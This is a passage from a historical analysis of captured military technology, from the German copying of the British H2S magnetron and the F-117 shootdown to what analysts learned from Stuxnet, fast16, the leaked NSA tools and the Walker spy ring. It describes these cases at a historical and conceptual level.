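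The electronics company Telefunken sent a young engineer, Hackenberg, to collect the pieces. In *A secret report by Hackenberg on the cavity magnetron*, Lovell recalled meeting him in the 1970s, when both were radio astronomers. Hackenberg said the find had not particularly surprised him, because the Germans already knew about the magnetron. Many years later Lovell received Hackenberg's February 1943 report, which described the magnetron as a copy of a Russian patent. Lovell looked up the Russian papers and found that researchers in Leningrad had built a similar device in the 1930s.

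Other evidence supports the engineer's account, although he was looking back over thirty years and might well have played down his surprise. CIOS, an Allied body that collected German technical secrets after the war, recorded that published accounts of a Russian cavity magnetron had reached Germany early in the conflict, so the principle was no secret. Hackenberg told Lovell that Hitler had ordered engineers to carry on with the equipment they already had. The Germans learned from the Rotterdam set that Britain had made the magnetron into a practical device and was flying it over Germany, which persuaded them to act on what they had already read.

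The Luftwaffe set up a committee, which first met in Berlin on 22 February. *The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology* (Bauer, 2009) follows its work through the minutes. The committee ordered six copies of H2S and later raised the number to 20. Bauer considers copying the sensible choice because a new design would have taken at least a year and technicians could swap captured British parts into a copy.

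It also ordered two kinds of receiver. Naxos was simple, with a rotating aerial, a crystal diode to detect the signal, and an amplifier. Korfu was more sensitive and could measure the exact wavelength. Neither had to generate a powerful beam, so the engineers could build both without first mastering the British magnetron.

| Session in 1943 | Detecting H2S | Copying H2S |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Technicians expect to build three Naxos a day by hand | Drawings and wooden models are ready, but the display needs a new design |
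| 19 May | The navy has five Naxos, probably on trial | Telefunken has delivered four copies of the magnetron |
| 1 June | The first Korfu works | The first set with all-German valves still needs some wiring |
| 22 June | Four Korfu prototypes are ready | A set made largely of British parts works on a Berlin flak tower and in the air |
| 23 July | Korfu has measured British signals during a raid on Berlin | The set's range is 6 km, when at least 20 should be possible |
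| 2 September | A Korfu stands on the Eiffel Tower | Engineers test how false reflectors affect the copied radar's screen |

By June the committee had a working radar and a working receiver, but it could not get enough of either. The receivers needed diodes that responded to centimetre waves, and German industry had stopped its microwave research shortly before the crash. In early June Telefunken was making 50 diodes a week, and the first ones were insensitive and unreliable. High-quality magnets were so scarce that some copies of H2S used magnets from British wrecks.

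Magnetron production was also fragile. In early June two firms together made six a week, but the committee wanted at least ten. One firm, the Sanitas Works, reached ten a week in July. Then the Sanitas workshop was lost, after the committee met on 2 September but before the minutes were written. The committee asked Telefunken to resume production at up to five a month and told everyone to stop unnecessary tests. Bauer argues that bombing and a shortage of engineers held the Germans back more than ignorance did, and these figures support him. The earlier decision to neglect microwaves still mattered, because it left the Germans to develop diodes during an emergency.

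Naxos entered service in September 1943, but only a few dozen sets were in use by the spring of 1944, when British intelligence learned of them. Some officers wanted to give up H2S in case night fighters were following its signals. Dudley Saward, Bomber Command's liaison officer with the radar engineers, found that losses had fallen from 4 to 2 per cent of flights while Naxos was in service. That was weak evidence, since losses also depended on targets, weather and tactics, and many bombers had received a new display that warned of fighters. In July a captured German crew said they used Naxos only for a first warning. Bomber Command kept H2S until the end of the war.

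Other countermeasures did worse. In June 1943 the committee thought a jammer called Roderich was promising and hoped for 300 a week, but valves were scarce. Roderich had only 5 watts of power and therefore little range, and the Germans abandoned it in 1944. They also floated metal reflectors on lakes to make false towns appear on British radar screens, but each reflector needed precise angles and had to stay in position.

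Meanwhile the British changed the radar's wavelength, and in November 1943 they flew a 3-centimetre H2S over Berlin. The committee had predicted such a move in April, and in June one member reported that Naxos also responded at 3 centimetres. By then German engineers had learned enough to do original work. According to the Centre for German Communication and related Technology's *F.F.O. paper on their magnetron design*, a Bavarian research institute presented its own magnetron designs for wavelengths between about 5 and 1.75 centimetres in March 1944. But the first German night-fighter radar with a magnetron, the Berlin, reached the front only in spring 1945. It had taken almost exactly the two years that the H2S engineers had forecast, and about 25 sets saw service.

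### Bruneval and Woodbridge

In February 1942, a year before the Rotterdam crash, British paratroopers landed near Bruneval, on the French coast, to capture a German radar that photographs had shown there. It was a Würzburg, which directed anti-aircraft guns and night fighters. The paratroopers brought a radar mechanic, who helped remove the parts that the scientists wanted, and they escaped by sea. The mechanic could choose what to take from a working set, while the Germans at Rotterdam had only what survived the crash. The parts showed which frequencies the Würzburg used and how little its operators could change them. The British used this information to prepare strips of foil that would produce false echoes.

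After such a raid, the owner also knows exactly what the enemy has taken. The raid made the British worry about their own laboratories, too. When reports placed German paratroopers near Cherbourg, across the Channel from the H2S engineers, the Air Ministry hurriedly moved the engineers inland to Malvern. The move delayed H2S, which the Germans later captured.

On 13 July 1944, a German night fighter followed a landing beacon in the wrong direction and landed by mistake at Woodbridge, in Suffolk. The British arrested the crew before they could destroy the equipment. It included Flensburg, a receiver that homed in on Monica, the radar that British bombers carried to warn of fighters behind them. The RAF told crews to switch Monica off. This needed no new equipment, and most aircraft already carried a replacement.

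The aircraft also carried SN-2, a radar that had puzzled the British for months. The Centre for German Communication and related Technology's *Some Aspects of German Airborne Radar Technology, 1942 to 1945* (2006) suggests that photographs of its aerials had misled them. An aerial of this type is normally half a wavelength long, so rods of 1.15 metres imply a wavelength of 2.3 metres and a frequency of 130 megahertz, which other German radars already used. But Telefunken had lowered the frequency to about 90 megahertz with a coil at the centre of each aerial, under a cover that hid it in photographs.

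The designers had assumed the enemy would find out eventually. They thought a new radar often had less than a year of useful life, and had planned from the start to spread SN-2 over several frequency bands.

### The F-117 in public and in combat

With stealth aircraft, the rival already knew a good deal before it had a wreck. Stealth is the reduction of the signals that give an aircraft away, above all its radar echo. Engineers measure the echo as a radar cross-section. For a given radar, the greatest distance at which it can detect an aircraft varies with the fourth root of that quantity:

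*detection range ∝ (radar cross-section)^¼*

Reducing the cross-section by a factor of 10,000 therefore cuts the detection range to a tenth. A radar that could detect an ordinary aircraft at 100 miles would still detect the stealthy one at 10 miles, but the stealthy aircraft can fly undetected between radars that are far apart.

The American press reported on stealth almost from the start. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, notes that the magazine Aviation Week described the first studies in June 1975 and later articles named the contractors and mentioned test flights. From 1977 a small demonstrator flew against several radars, including Soviet ones, and they could hardly detect it.

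On 22 August 1980, during an election campaign, Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced stealth technology, which he said "alters the military balance significantly". The programme's managers were shocked. The Carter administration wanted to answer critics of its decision to cancel the B-1 bomber, and stealth would soon need budgets too large to hide. But Brown revealed only the research. The F-117 first flew in 1981, became operational at a remote base in Nevada in October 1983, and remained officially secret for five more years.

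Secrecy limited how commanders could use the F-117. In 1986 the Air Force nearly sent it against Libya, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger did not want to reveal it. That year a toy company sold a model of a "stealth fighter" that looked little like the real one, so outsiders knew the aircraft probably existed but not what it looked like. The Pentagon showed it to the public on 10 November 1988, just after the presidential election.

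The CIA believed that Moscow understood the American programmes fairly well, but in 1985 American intelligence predicted that stealth aircraft could penetrate Soviet defences for at least another decade. The Soviet Union had poor facilities for measuring radar echoes, its sensors and computers were limited, and it usually took about ten years to develop a new system. The prediction calls for some caution because the Americans were assessing their own advantage, but the CIA had an unusually good source in Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Soviet radar design bureau who spied for it until 1985. According to Mahnken, the Soviet air-defence budget rose by 8 per cent a year after the F-117's deployment.

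The United States used the aircraft sparingly in Panama in 1989 and extensively against Iraq in 1991. On 27 March 1999, the fourth night of NATO's air war over Kosovo, a Serbian battery shot one down north-west of Belgrade with SA-3 missiles, a Soviet type from the early 1960s. Mahnken attributes the loss to luck, simple tactics, Serbian adaptation to American habits and poor planning by overconfident American forces.

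By the usual account, the Americans had flown similar routes on successive nights, so the Serbs had some idea where to wait. They first picked up the aircraft with an old search radar with a wavelength of about two metres. The F-117's flat panels deflect a wave best when they are much larger than the wavelength, so they gave less protection against this radar. The search radar was too imprecise to guide a missile, but the crew could use it to aim their guidance radar. They switched the guidance radar on only briefly, because NATO aircraft carried missiles that homed in on radar signals.

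The Serbs did all this without a wreck to study. They could watch how the Americans used the aircraft and combine what they saw with radar principles that any air-defence officer knew.

### What the wreck could add

Specialists could learn from the wreck how thick the F-117's radar-absorbing coatings were, what they contained, how technicians had sealed the joints, and how the builders had shielded the engines and cockpit. They could also put pieces in front of their radars and measure the echo. The aircraft's general shape had already been public for more than ten years by 1999, but the wreck could not show how the designers had chosen that shape over others. The F-117 was also no longer the latest design, since the B-2 bomber relied on smooth curves instead of flat panels.

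In the 1970s Lockheed's engineers calculated how radar waves scatter from edges using equations that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published in Moscow in 1962. Soviet designers had access to this work for years without building a stealth aircraft, just as German engineers had read about the Russian magnetron without building a radar around it.

Serbia kept parts of the aircraft and displayed them at a museum in Belgrade. Mahnken writes that the Serbs reportedly gave pieces to Russia, and that Russian scientists purportedly used them to improve their air defences. According to the headline of a 2001 Aviation Week report he cites, Russians had admitted testing the aircraft. Russia therefore probably had access to the wreckage, but it is much harder to establish whether this improved its air defences, because Russia was developing better radars anyway and outsiders cannot tell which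 changes came from the wreckage.

The evidence for Chinese access is thinner. In 2011 Davor Domazet-Lošo, a Croatian admiral and chief of staff during the Kosovo war, said Chinese agents had travelled around the crash area buying pieces from farmers. His account is plausible, since the debris was scattered over farmland, but it does not show what the agents obtained or whether Chinese designers used it. China was already working on stealth and could learn from published research and espionage.

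In May 2011, American special forces used secret stealth helicopters in the raid on Osama bin Laden's house in Abbottabad, Pakistan. One crashed, and the soldiers blew up most of it, but the tail survived outside the compound wall. Photographs showed an unfamiliar shape and a cover over the tail rotor. American officials later told reporters that Pakistan had let Chinese engineers examine the wreckage, which Pakistan and China denied. Even if the engineers did see it, they had mainly the tail, and the helicopter's noise and radar echo depended on the whole machine.

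In December 2011, Iran displayed an almost intact RQ-170, an American stealth reconnaissance drone. Iran said it had taken control of the aircraft electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Iran later showed drones with a very similar shape. Israel shot one down in 2018 and said the drone's design derived from the RQ-170. Iran had evidently copied the shape and built a drone that flew, but this does not prove that it matched the RQ-170's coatings, sensors or secure communications.

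### Why copying is hard

In a 2019 article in *International Security*, the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued that modern weapons are much harder to copy than earlier ones. A modern fighter has so many interacting parts that copying it raises problems that drawings don't solve. Solving them takes experienced engineers, specialised suppliers and testing facilities, which a country needs many years to build up. Gilli and Gilli contrasted imperial Germany, which quickly built battleships to rival Britain's new ones before 1914, with China, which has long struggled to match the American F-22 fighter despite extensive espionage.

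However, a stealth fighter is an extreme example. Iran's drones suggest that a country with a much smaller industry can make something useful from a simpler captured aircraft. An imitator may also accept inferior copies if it can make enough of them. A slow imitator can still catch up eventually, so the argument is more about how long a lead lasts than whether it lasts forever. A weapon that is hard to copy can also still be countered, as the Serbs showed with a missile almost forty years old.

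The magnetron offers a rough test of how much captured equipment gives away, because the United States and Germany both obtained working specimens from Britain. The Americans got theirs in September 1940 from a British mission, along with drawings and a physicist who could explain it. They set up a large radar laboratory that autumn, and Blanchard and colleagues judge that the resulting sets gave the Allies a lead of two or three years over German radar. German engineers started with wreckage in February 1943. They could copy the valve within about three months, but they could not produce enough diodes, magnets and magnetrons for a fleet of radars. The comparison is unfair to the Germans, who started more than two years later and whose factories were being bombed. Still, the copper block that had so worried the Air Ministry was one of the few parts they could reproduce quickly.

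## Weapons made of code: Stuxnet, fast16 and stolen exploits

German engineers needed scarce parts to reproduce the magnetron, but someone who captures a hostile program can copy it in seconds, and the copy works as well as the original. The attacker also has to give the target a copy, because a program must get onto a computer to affect it.

But a victim can hold a copy for years without understanding or even noticing it. The Germans could hardly overlook a bomber that had crashed near Rotterdam, whereas the owner of an infected computer has one strange file among many thousands of ordinary ones and usually no reason to look for it. An analyst who finds the file must reverse engineer it, working backwards from the machine instructions to their purpose. After Stuxnet was discovered, analysts needed about five months to work out which machines it attacked. A sample of another sabotage program,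 fast16, sat in a public collection for at least eight years before anyone explained it.

### The first Stuxnet

Stuxnet targeted Natanz, the plant where Iran enriched uranium. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or, with further enrichment, a bomb. The plant used centrifuges, tall tubes that spin uranium gas at very high speed. Iran had piped them together in groups of 164 called cascades. According to The Hacker News, a security news site, most observers attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel.

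Iran's IR-1 centrifuge was an obsolete design that broke often. Langner (2013) explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that the Iranians coped by making centrifuges faster than they lost them and by building a protection system that closed valves around a failing machine so that the rest of the cascade could keep running. Because breakages were common, a few more caused by the attackers would not have looked like sabotage.

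Work on Stuxnet had begun by November 2005, and the first known version was in use at Natanz by November 2007. The journalist Kim Zetter writes in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (Zetter Zero Day) that a Dutch agent secretly installed it. This version took over the protection system and closed valves so that gas could enter the centrifuges but not leave, and the rising pressure stressed the rotors. At the start of each attack, the program recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and then replayed them in a loop to the control room.

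The attackers could have done far more damage. Langner points out that if the pressure had risen until the gas turned solid, hundreds of centrifuges would have broken at once, but Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. The program instead monitored the machines closely and stopped early. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), the program attacked only six of the 18 cascades in a section of the plant, which could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious. The Allies had made a similar choice with the Fido torpedo, accepting fewer sinkings to keep the weapon secret for longer.

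In 2007, the year this version went into use, an unidentified person uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files with many antivirus programs and shares them with security companies. No company understood it. According to Langner, it looked much like an ordinary, perhaps pirated, project file for industrial controllers made by the German company Siemens.

### A second version that spread

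In 2009 the attackers switched to targeting the centrifuges' motors. The new version sent commands to speed them up by about a third for 15 minutes. Roughly a month later it slowed them almost to a stop and brought them back up to speed, which took the rotors through speeds at which they vibrate and can break.

Langner, who analysed the code, found that Stuxnet replayed recorded readings only during the pressure attack, although popular accounts often say it did so during these speed attacks too. The later version instead suspended the controller's normal program. The speed stored in the controller's memory then stopped updating, and any display that relied on it kept showing the last normal figure. The frozen number looked right because a centrifuge should run at a constant speed.

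Someone had to carry the first version to the right computer on a laptop or a USB stick. The new version was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Langner infers that the attackers had lost the access they needed to deliver the program by hand, or that contractors they could not reach directly had installed the motor controls. The attackers also used stolen digital certificates so that Windows would accept part of the worm as legitimate software.

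*W32 Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), the main analysis by the security company Symantec, reports that Stuxnet used four flaws in Microsoft Windows that were unpatched at the time. Two of these "zero-day" flaws were less secret than the term suggests. A magazine had published details of one in April 2009. Another program had used the other by November 2008, though analysts recognised this only after studying Stuxnet. Microsoft patched both in 2010.

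Each copy of the worm kept a record of the computers it had passed through. From 3,280 samples, Falliere and colleagues traced about 12,000 infections back to ten initial infections, which took place between June 2009 and May 2010 at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. By late September 2010 they had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran.

Langner thinks the worm spread beyond Natanz because contractors carried it to their other clients, whose networks had links to further companies. He rejects the well-known story that a programming error let it escape onto the internet when an engineer connected his laptop to an infected controller, because the controllers held only the attack code and nothing that could infect a laptop. Infected computers reported back to the attackers, so the attackers had evidently expected some spread. The worm was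 built to sabotage only the equipment it recognised, and most of the 100,000 infected computers could not harm a centrifuge, but each held a copy that someone might examine.

### Five months of reading

VirusBlokAda, a little-known antivirus company in Belarus, reported the worm on 17 June 2010. Langner thinks the second version's collection of Windows exploits (code that takes advantage of flaws) gave it away, because even an inattentive analyst could see that they were unusual. Outsiders learned about the weapon in stages over the following months.

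| Date | What outsiders learned or did |
|---|---|
| 17 June 2010 | VirusBlokAda reports the worm and one of the flaws it uses to spread |
| 2 August 2010 | Microsoft repairs that flaw |
| 6 August 2010 | Symantec reports that the worm hides code on industrial controllers |
| 14 September 2010 | Microsoft repairs a second flaw |
| 16 September 2010 | Langner's team publishes its view that the target is Iran's nuclear programme |
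| 12 November 2010 | Symantec narrows the target to devices that set the speed of motors |
| February 2013 | Symantec publishes its analysis of the 2007 version |

Langner recalls that for months nobody wanted to believe his team's conclusion about Iran. Even Symantec's finding in November left room for doubt, because frequency converters have many uses besides centrifuge plants, as Albright and Stricker (2010) noted in *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters*. A month later, analysts at Albright and Stricker's institute found better evidence that the worm had been aimed at Iran's IR-1 centrifuge. It returned the motors to a frequency of 1,064 hertz, and an official who followed Iran's programme had told the institute in 2008 that this was the IR-1's nominal frequency. Few other machines would explain such a specific number.

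When VirusBlokAda reported Stuxnet, the second version had gone undetected for about 12 months, counting from its earliest sample, and the first had been in use for about two and a half years. Some writing on the timing of cyber attacks puts the undetected period at 17 months, which would mean it began in early 2009, before any known sample of the second version.

Microsoft repaired the first flaw 46 days after the report, before anyone outside had worked out what the worm was for. Its engineers only needed to know how the worm spread between Windows computers. But repairing Windows did little about what the worm did after it reached a controller. Langner found that it used features Siemens had built into the controllers on purpose, rather than flaws. He expected such features to stay in place for years, because changing them would mean redesigning equipment already installed in plants around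 the world.

The second version also exposed the first, because it still contained the code for the pressure attack, although that code no longer ran. Langner considers it careless to have left the code in, and thinks that without it analysts might never have found the 2007 version. Using the magnetron in bombers had put Coastal Command's radar at similar risk.

### How many centrifuges, and how much time

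The best evidence of damage comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited Natanz regularly and counted the centrifuges. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) used these counts to estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. In one section of the plant, 11 of 18 cascades were disconnected.

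Officials close to the agency had put normal breakage at up to 10 per cent a year. For the 8,692 centrifuges the plant had at its peak, that would be about 870 a year, or a little over 200 in three months. Losing 1,000 in a few months was well out of the ordinary. The dates also fit, since an Iranian official said in November 2010 that a virus had reached the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago".

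But Albright and colleagues did not claim to have proved that Stuxnet caused the losses. A badly made batch of centrifuges could have produced the same losses, although it was odd that the batch had run for so long before failing. They could not confirm that Natanz used the motor controls that the worm targeted. They also calculated that the 15-minute attack would probably end before the rotors reached the speed certain to destroy them, though a lower speed might have been enough.

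Estimates of the time gained differ more widely. Langner estimates that Stuxnet delayed Iran's programme by two years, but does not show how he reached that figure. Yet Iran's output of enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, when most of the damage appeared. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011) quotes a draft report by Albright's institute, which concluded that the worm had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed "the continued buildup of low-enriched uranium".

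Both could be partly right, because Iran might have produced even more without the worm. The centrifuges were performing far below their design, and nobody can know how Natanz would have run without the attack. But the inspectors' figures are stronger evidence than an estimate given without a calculation, and they suggest a modest effect. Langner himself notes that in the summer of 2010 Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges in operation and about 5,000 spares. He argues that even wrecking every machine at once would have set Iran back no more than two years.

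Inspectors also recorded an unexplained halt to enrichment in November 2010 (Albright, Stricker and Walrond, 2010, *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*). By then the worm had been public for five months. Iran may have stopped the plant to clean its computers, in which case the halt resulted from the worm's discovery rather than from an attack.

### What Iran learned, and what everyone else learned

Before June 2010, the only evidence of the attack that engineers at Natanz had was unexplained breakages in machines that had always been prone to break. Langner thinks they could have detected the second version on their own. It stopped the controllers' normal program for up to an hour at a time, and in his laboratory it produced network traffic that no specialist could miss. Staff without ear protection might also have heard 164 centrifuges slowing down together.

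But a former member of Iran's computer emergency team told him that the team did no testing of its own in 2010 and was following the foreign analyses. Unlike the Admiralty, which had needed Albert Wood to take the mine apart, Iran could read analyses by companies in California and Hamburg for free.

Iran could use these analyses to find the infected computers and remove the worm. In August 2010 its telecommunications provider cut the connection to the attackers' servers, so the attackers could no longer update the worm or watch it spread. They had never had a way to remove it from an infected controller. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted in November that foreign software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges".

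The discovery also harmed Iran in one way. Zetter writes that afterwards its engineers suspected sabotage whenever equipment failed. They had already wasted time looking for faults in the centrifuges while they wrongly trusted their equipment, and now they could waste more looking for attackers behind ordinary faults. The U-boat command had made a similar mistake when it banned one receiver after another.

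The analyses of Stuxnet showed people outside Iran how an attacker can use controllers to damage many kinds of machinery, not just centrifuges, while operators see nothing wrong. Langner believed that around 30 countries had offensive cyber programmes in 2013 and that all the serious ones would study these techniques. Dark Reading's *Stuxnet's Earlier Version Much More Powerful And Dangerous, New Analysis Finds* also quotes his worry that skilled people would package such code into tools that attackers with much less expertise could use.

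However, much of the effort behind Stuxnet went into work other than writing code. The attackers needed detailed knowledge of one secret plant. Langner infers that they also tested the weapon on a working cascade with real uranium gas, since both attacks would have behaved differently on empty centrifuges. Falliere and colleagues estimated that the second version took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting testers and managers. Someone who obtains a copy of the worm does not get this knowledge or equipment with it.

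Langner answers that imitators would choose easier targets. Power stations and chemical plants use standard equipment from a handful of suppliers, so an attacker could learn about one and apply the knowledge to many. His business is protecting such plants, so he has some interest in the warning. But he is right to distinguish copying the weapon from copying the method behind it, because only the weapon was tied to Natanz.

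### Fast16

In April 2026 the research arm of the security company SentinelOne described a sabotage program that nobody had publicly identified before. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) dates the program's main components to July and August 2005, a year when work on Stuxnet was under way. Fast16 altered engineering software as the computer loaded it, so that certain calculations came out wrong.

Fast16 spread through the local network so that an engineer who doubted a result and repeated the calculation on another computer would get the same wrong answer. Before spreading, it checked for 18 security products, and it did not spread if it found one.

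The exposure of fast16 began in April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published files that it had apparently taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One file listed the names of programs that American hackers might find on a computer they had broken into, with advice on whether to leave. The advice for "fast16" was "Nothing to see here – carry on". The list showed that the NSA knew of the program, but didn't explain what the program did.

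By then a copy may have been on VirusTotal. The Hacker News dates the upload to 8 October 2016, while Zetter gives October 2017. SentinelOne's phrase "nearly a decade ago" fits the earlier date better. In 2026 only one of the site's antivirus programs flagged the file as malicious, and with low confidence.

SentinelOne's Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade found the sample in 2019. According to Zetter, he and his colleague Vitaly Kamluk tried for years to work out its purpose and succeeded only when they used AI. SentinelOne has since turned the investigation into a test of whether AI models can do such an analysis on their own. If they can, attackers will have less reason to expect that a captured program will not be understood.

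SentinelOne had suggested three engineering programs as possible targets. In May 2026 Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed one of them, LS-DYNA, and added another, AUTODYN. Engineers use both to simulate car crashes and explosions. Symantec found that fast16 interfered only with simulations of high explosives. It also waited until the simulated material was as dense as uranium becomes when explosives compress it inside a nuclear weapon, so it had hardly any use except to disrupt the design of a bomb.

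Accounts differ on what the engineers would have seen. Zetter reports that the false figures made a successful design look like a failure. Symantec's test showed the simulated uranium compressing more than it should have, and its researchers left open whether the false results would make a design look better or worse than it was. Either way, the engineers would probably have blamed their design or the simulation software. Zetter quotes Symantec researcher Vikram Thakur, who pointed out that people still mostly trusted computers in 2005.

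No victim has come forward, and nobody has confirmed that an operation took place. SentinelOne calls the program "deployed", and there are two reasons to think it was. First, the NSA told its hackers to expect the program, which it would hardly have done if the program existed only in a laboratory. Second, Symantec found code for up to ten versions of the simulation software, and the attackers had added the code for at least one older version after the code for a newer one. Perhaps the engineers had gone back to the older software when their results looked wrong, and the attackers followed them. This is a reasonable inference, but still a guess about people nobody has identified.

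Iran is the most likely target. David Albright, the physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, points to the date, the interest in uranium and the access the attackers needed, but says he cannot rule out North Korea or possibly Syria. In *A Psychological Warfare to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, the Chinese security company Antiy praises the technical work but treats its publication as a display of American power. This claim about motives does not help identify the target.

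If an operation did take place, it stayed secret for about 21 years, far longer than the weapon was useful. The driver that altered the calculations does not run on Windows 7, released in 2009, or on any later version. The delay between capturing fast16 and understanding it also protected the secrecy of Stuxnet. If someone had explained fast16 in 2006, Iran would have had good reason to suspect the computers at Natanz before Stuxnet arrived.

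### The Shadow Brokers leak

A copycat would have little use for fast16 or Stuxnet without a very similar target. But the tools the Shadow Brokers released worked against ordinary Windows computers all over the world.

The group released a few samples in August 2016 and offered the rest to the highest bidder. CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team of the European Union's institutions, dates the main release to 14 April 2017. The tools came from the Equation Group, security researchers' name for a very skilled team of hackers linked to the NSA. They included EternalBlue, an exploit that could take over a Windows computer across a network.

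Criminals and governments received these tools in working order, along with the software for managing them, so they did not need to reverse engineer them. In May 2017, a month after the main release, an attacker used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a worm that locked people's files and demanded payment. NotPetya, which wrecked computers in many countries, followed in June. According to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019), both attacks used leaked tools and each caused billions of dollars in damage.

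Microsoft had released a patch in March, a month before the leak, so WannaCry spread among computers whose owners had not yet installed it. Ships still waiting for degaussing in 1940 had been similarly vulnerable, but only Germany was laying the mines. After April 2017, anyone with modest skills could use EternalBlue against any unpatched computer, including those in the United States.

### Buckeye

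At least one group had some of these tools before the leak. The espionage group Buckeye had attacked mainly American organisations since 2009, and researchers have linked it to China's Ministry of State Security, as SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak* reports. Symantec's *Buckeye* reports that the group used an Equation Group tool called DoublePulsar against a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016, and attacked a Belgian educational institution in the same way an hour later. The Shadow Brokers published DoublePulsar more than a year after these attacks.

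DoublePulsar is a backdoor, a program that lets an attacker back into a computer after the first break-in. Symantec does not know how Buckeye got it. Its researchers think Buckeye may have recorded the network traffic from an Equation Group attack and rebuilt the tool from that. They found less support for the explanations that Buckeye broke into a poorly protected Equation Group server or that an insider passed the tool on.

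Some of the evidence fits the first explanation well. Buckeye never used the Equation Group's software for managing its tools, which a thief who broke into a server might have found with them. Buckeye's version of DoublePulsar could also attack newer editions of Windows than the leaked version could, and it had an extra layer of disguise, possibly added by the original authors, so it may have come from a more recent attack than the leaked files. But a thief who found only a few files, or an insider who chose what to pass on, could explain the same facts.

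If Buckeye did rebuild the tool from traffic, this would be the first such case Symantec had seen. People had long discussed the possibility in theory, according to the company's statement in Scoop's *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*. An attacker whose tool was copied this way would not learn of it from its own operation, which might seem to have gone perfectly. The NSA could have kept using DoublePulsar for a year without knowing that someone else was using it too.

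Buckeye wrote its own exploit tool to install the backdoor. The tool combined a flaw that the Equation Group also used with another that Buckeye seems to have found itself. Both were zero-days in March 2016. By September Buckeye had extended the tool to more kinds of Windows computer. It worked faster than the German radar engineers had, but it had years of experience with zero-days and more than wreckage to work from. A less capable group might have recorded the same traffic and been unable to use it.

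Buckeye's tools also stayed in use after the group was exposed. The group seemed to disappear in mid-2017, and American prosecutors charged three alleged members that November. But somebody kept using the exploit tool and the backdoor until at least September 2018, when Symantec told Microsoft about Buckeye's own flaw. Microsoft fixed it on 12 March 2019. The latest copy of the exploit tool that Symantec found dates from 23 March, so its unknown owner was still working on it eleven days after the fix.

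## Exposure without use: spies, leaks and deliberate announcements

The Shadow Brokers could have published the NSA's tools even if the agency's hackers had never used them. A state that keeps a weapon in reserve gives the enemy no wreckage to study, but it still has to trust the people who build the weapon, guard it and send messages about it. During the Cold War, the United States prepared to sink the Soviet Union's missile submarines if war broke out. It never did, but one of the US Navy's own communications specialists sold the Soviet Union the means to find out about these preparations.

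### Listening for the Yankees

Missile submarines are supposed to survive a nuclear attack by hiding at sea, so that their country can always strike back. In the late 1960s the best Soviet type was what NATO called the Yankee. Its missiles had a short range, so it had to patrol fairly close to American shores.

It was also noisy. CSBA's *Is America's Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?* explains that a nuclear submarine's machinery makes continuous noise, which passive sonar (equipment that only listens) can detect at long range. The US Navy had discovered this weakness during exercises with its own nuclear submarines.

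*Open Source Document That Discusses Soviet Knowledge of SOSUS* (Rule, 2013) quotes a Russian reference work on how Yankee submarines were tracked. A Yankee heading into the Atlantic travelled at 12 to 14 knots and took 11 to 13 days to reach its patrol area. On the way it had to pass SOSUS, a network of American listening devices on the seabed across the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain and farther north. When SOSUS detected a submarine, an aircraft went out to fix its position and course, and a surface ship or attack submarine could then follow it. The Yankees' strict sailing schedule made this easier. Their captains tried hiding beside noisy merchant ships and changing course to check for followers. The Soviet navy also sent attack submarines as escorts, but these were even louder and gave the Yankees away.

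American submarines often followed Soviet missile submarines within 200 yards, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985). Navy officials believed that at this distance an American crew could hear the Soviet crew opening the missile hatches and might sink the submarine before it fired. *Shadowing Soviet subs during the cold war* (2015) reports that an American submarine followed nearly every Yankee-class submarine that came within range of the United States. The advantage depended on the Soviet submarines staying noisy and continuing to patrol in the open ocean, and on the Soviet navy not realising how often the Americans followed them.

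In the 2021 International Security podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, the political scientist Austin Long, who has studied the case with Brendan Rittenhouse Green, gave two reasons for the secrecy. The tracking provided warning of Soviet preparations for a major war, which the United States had few other ways to get. American officials also expected that the Soviets could fix the problem fairly easily once they understood it.

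### The Walker ring

John Walker, a navy warrant officer who worked in communications, began spying for the Soviet Union in 1967 and helped it decipher American naval messages. He later recruited his son, his brother and a friend. The FBI arrested all four in 1985, and USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014) calls the case the biggest espionage leak in the navy's history. CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* suggests that the Americans may have made the same mistake as the Germans, who were overconfident in Enigma.

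A Soviet captain usually could not hear an American submarine following his own. But someone reading American messages could learn how often Soviet submarines were being followed, which was the fact the Americans most needed to hide. The public learned nothing, and the United States took some time to work out why Soviet behaviour was changing.

The Soviet Union built missiles with a much longer range and moved its missile submarines to waters near home, where its ships and aircraft could protect them. Western analysts called these areas bastions. The Los Angeles Times places the bastions in the Arctic Ocean and the Sea of Okhotsk, and dates the Soviet effort to build quieter submarines to about 1975. The National Interest's *The Soviet Navy Had Help in Building This Submarine* (2020) reports that some naval circles supposedly called the Victor III, a much quieter attack submarine, the "Walker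 submarine".

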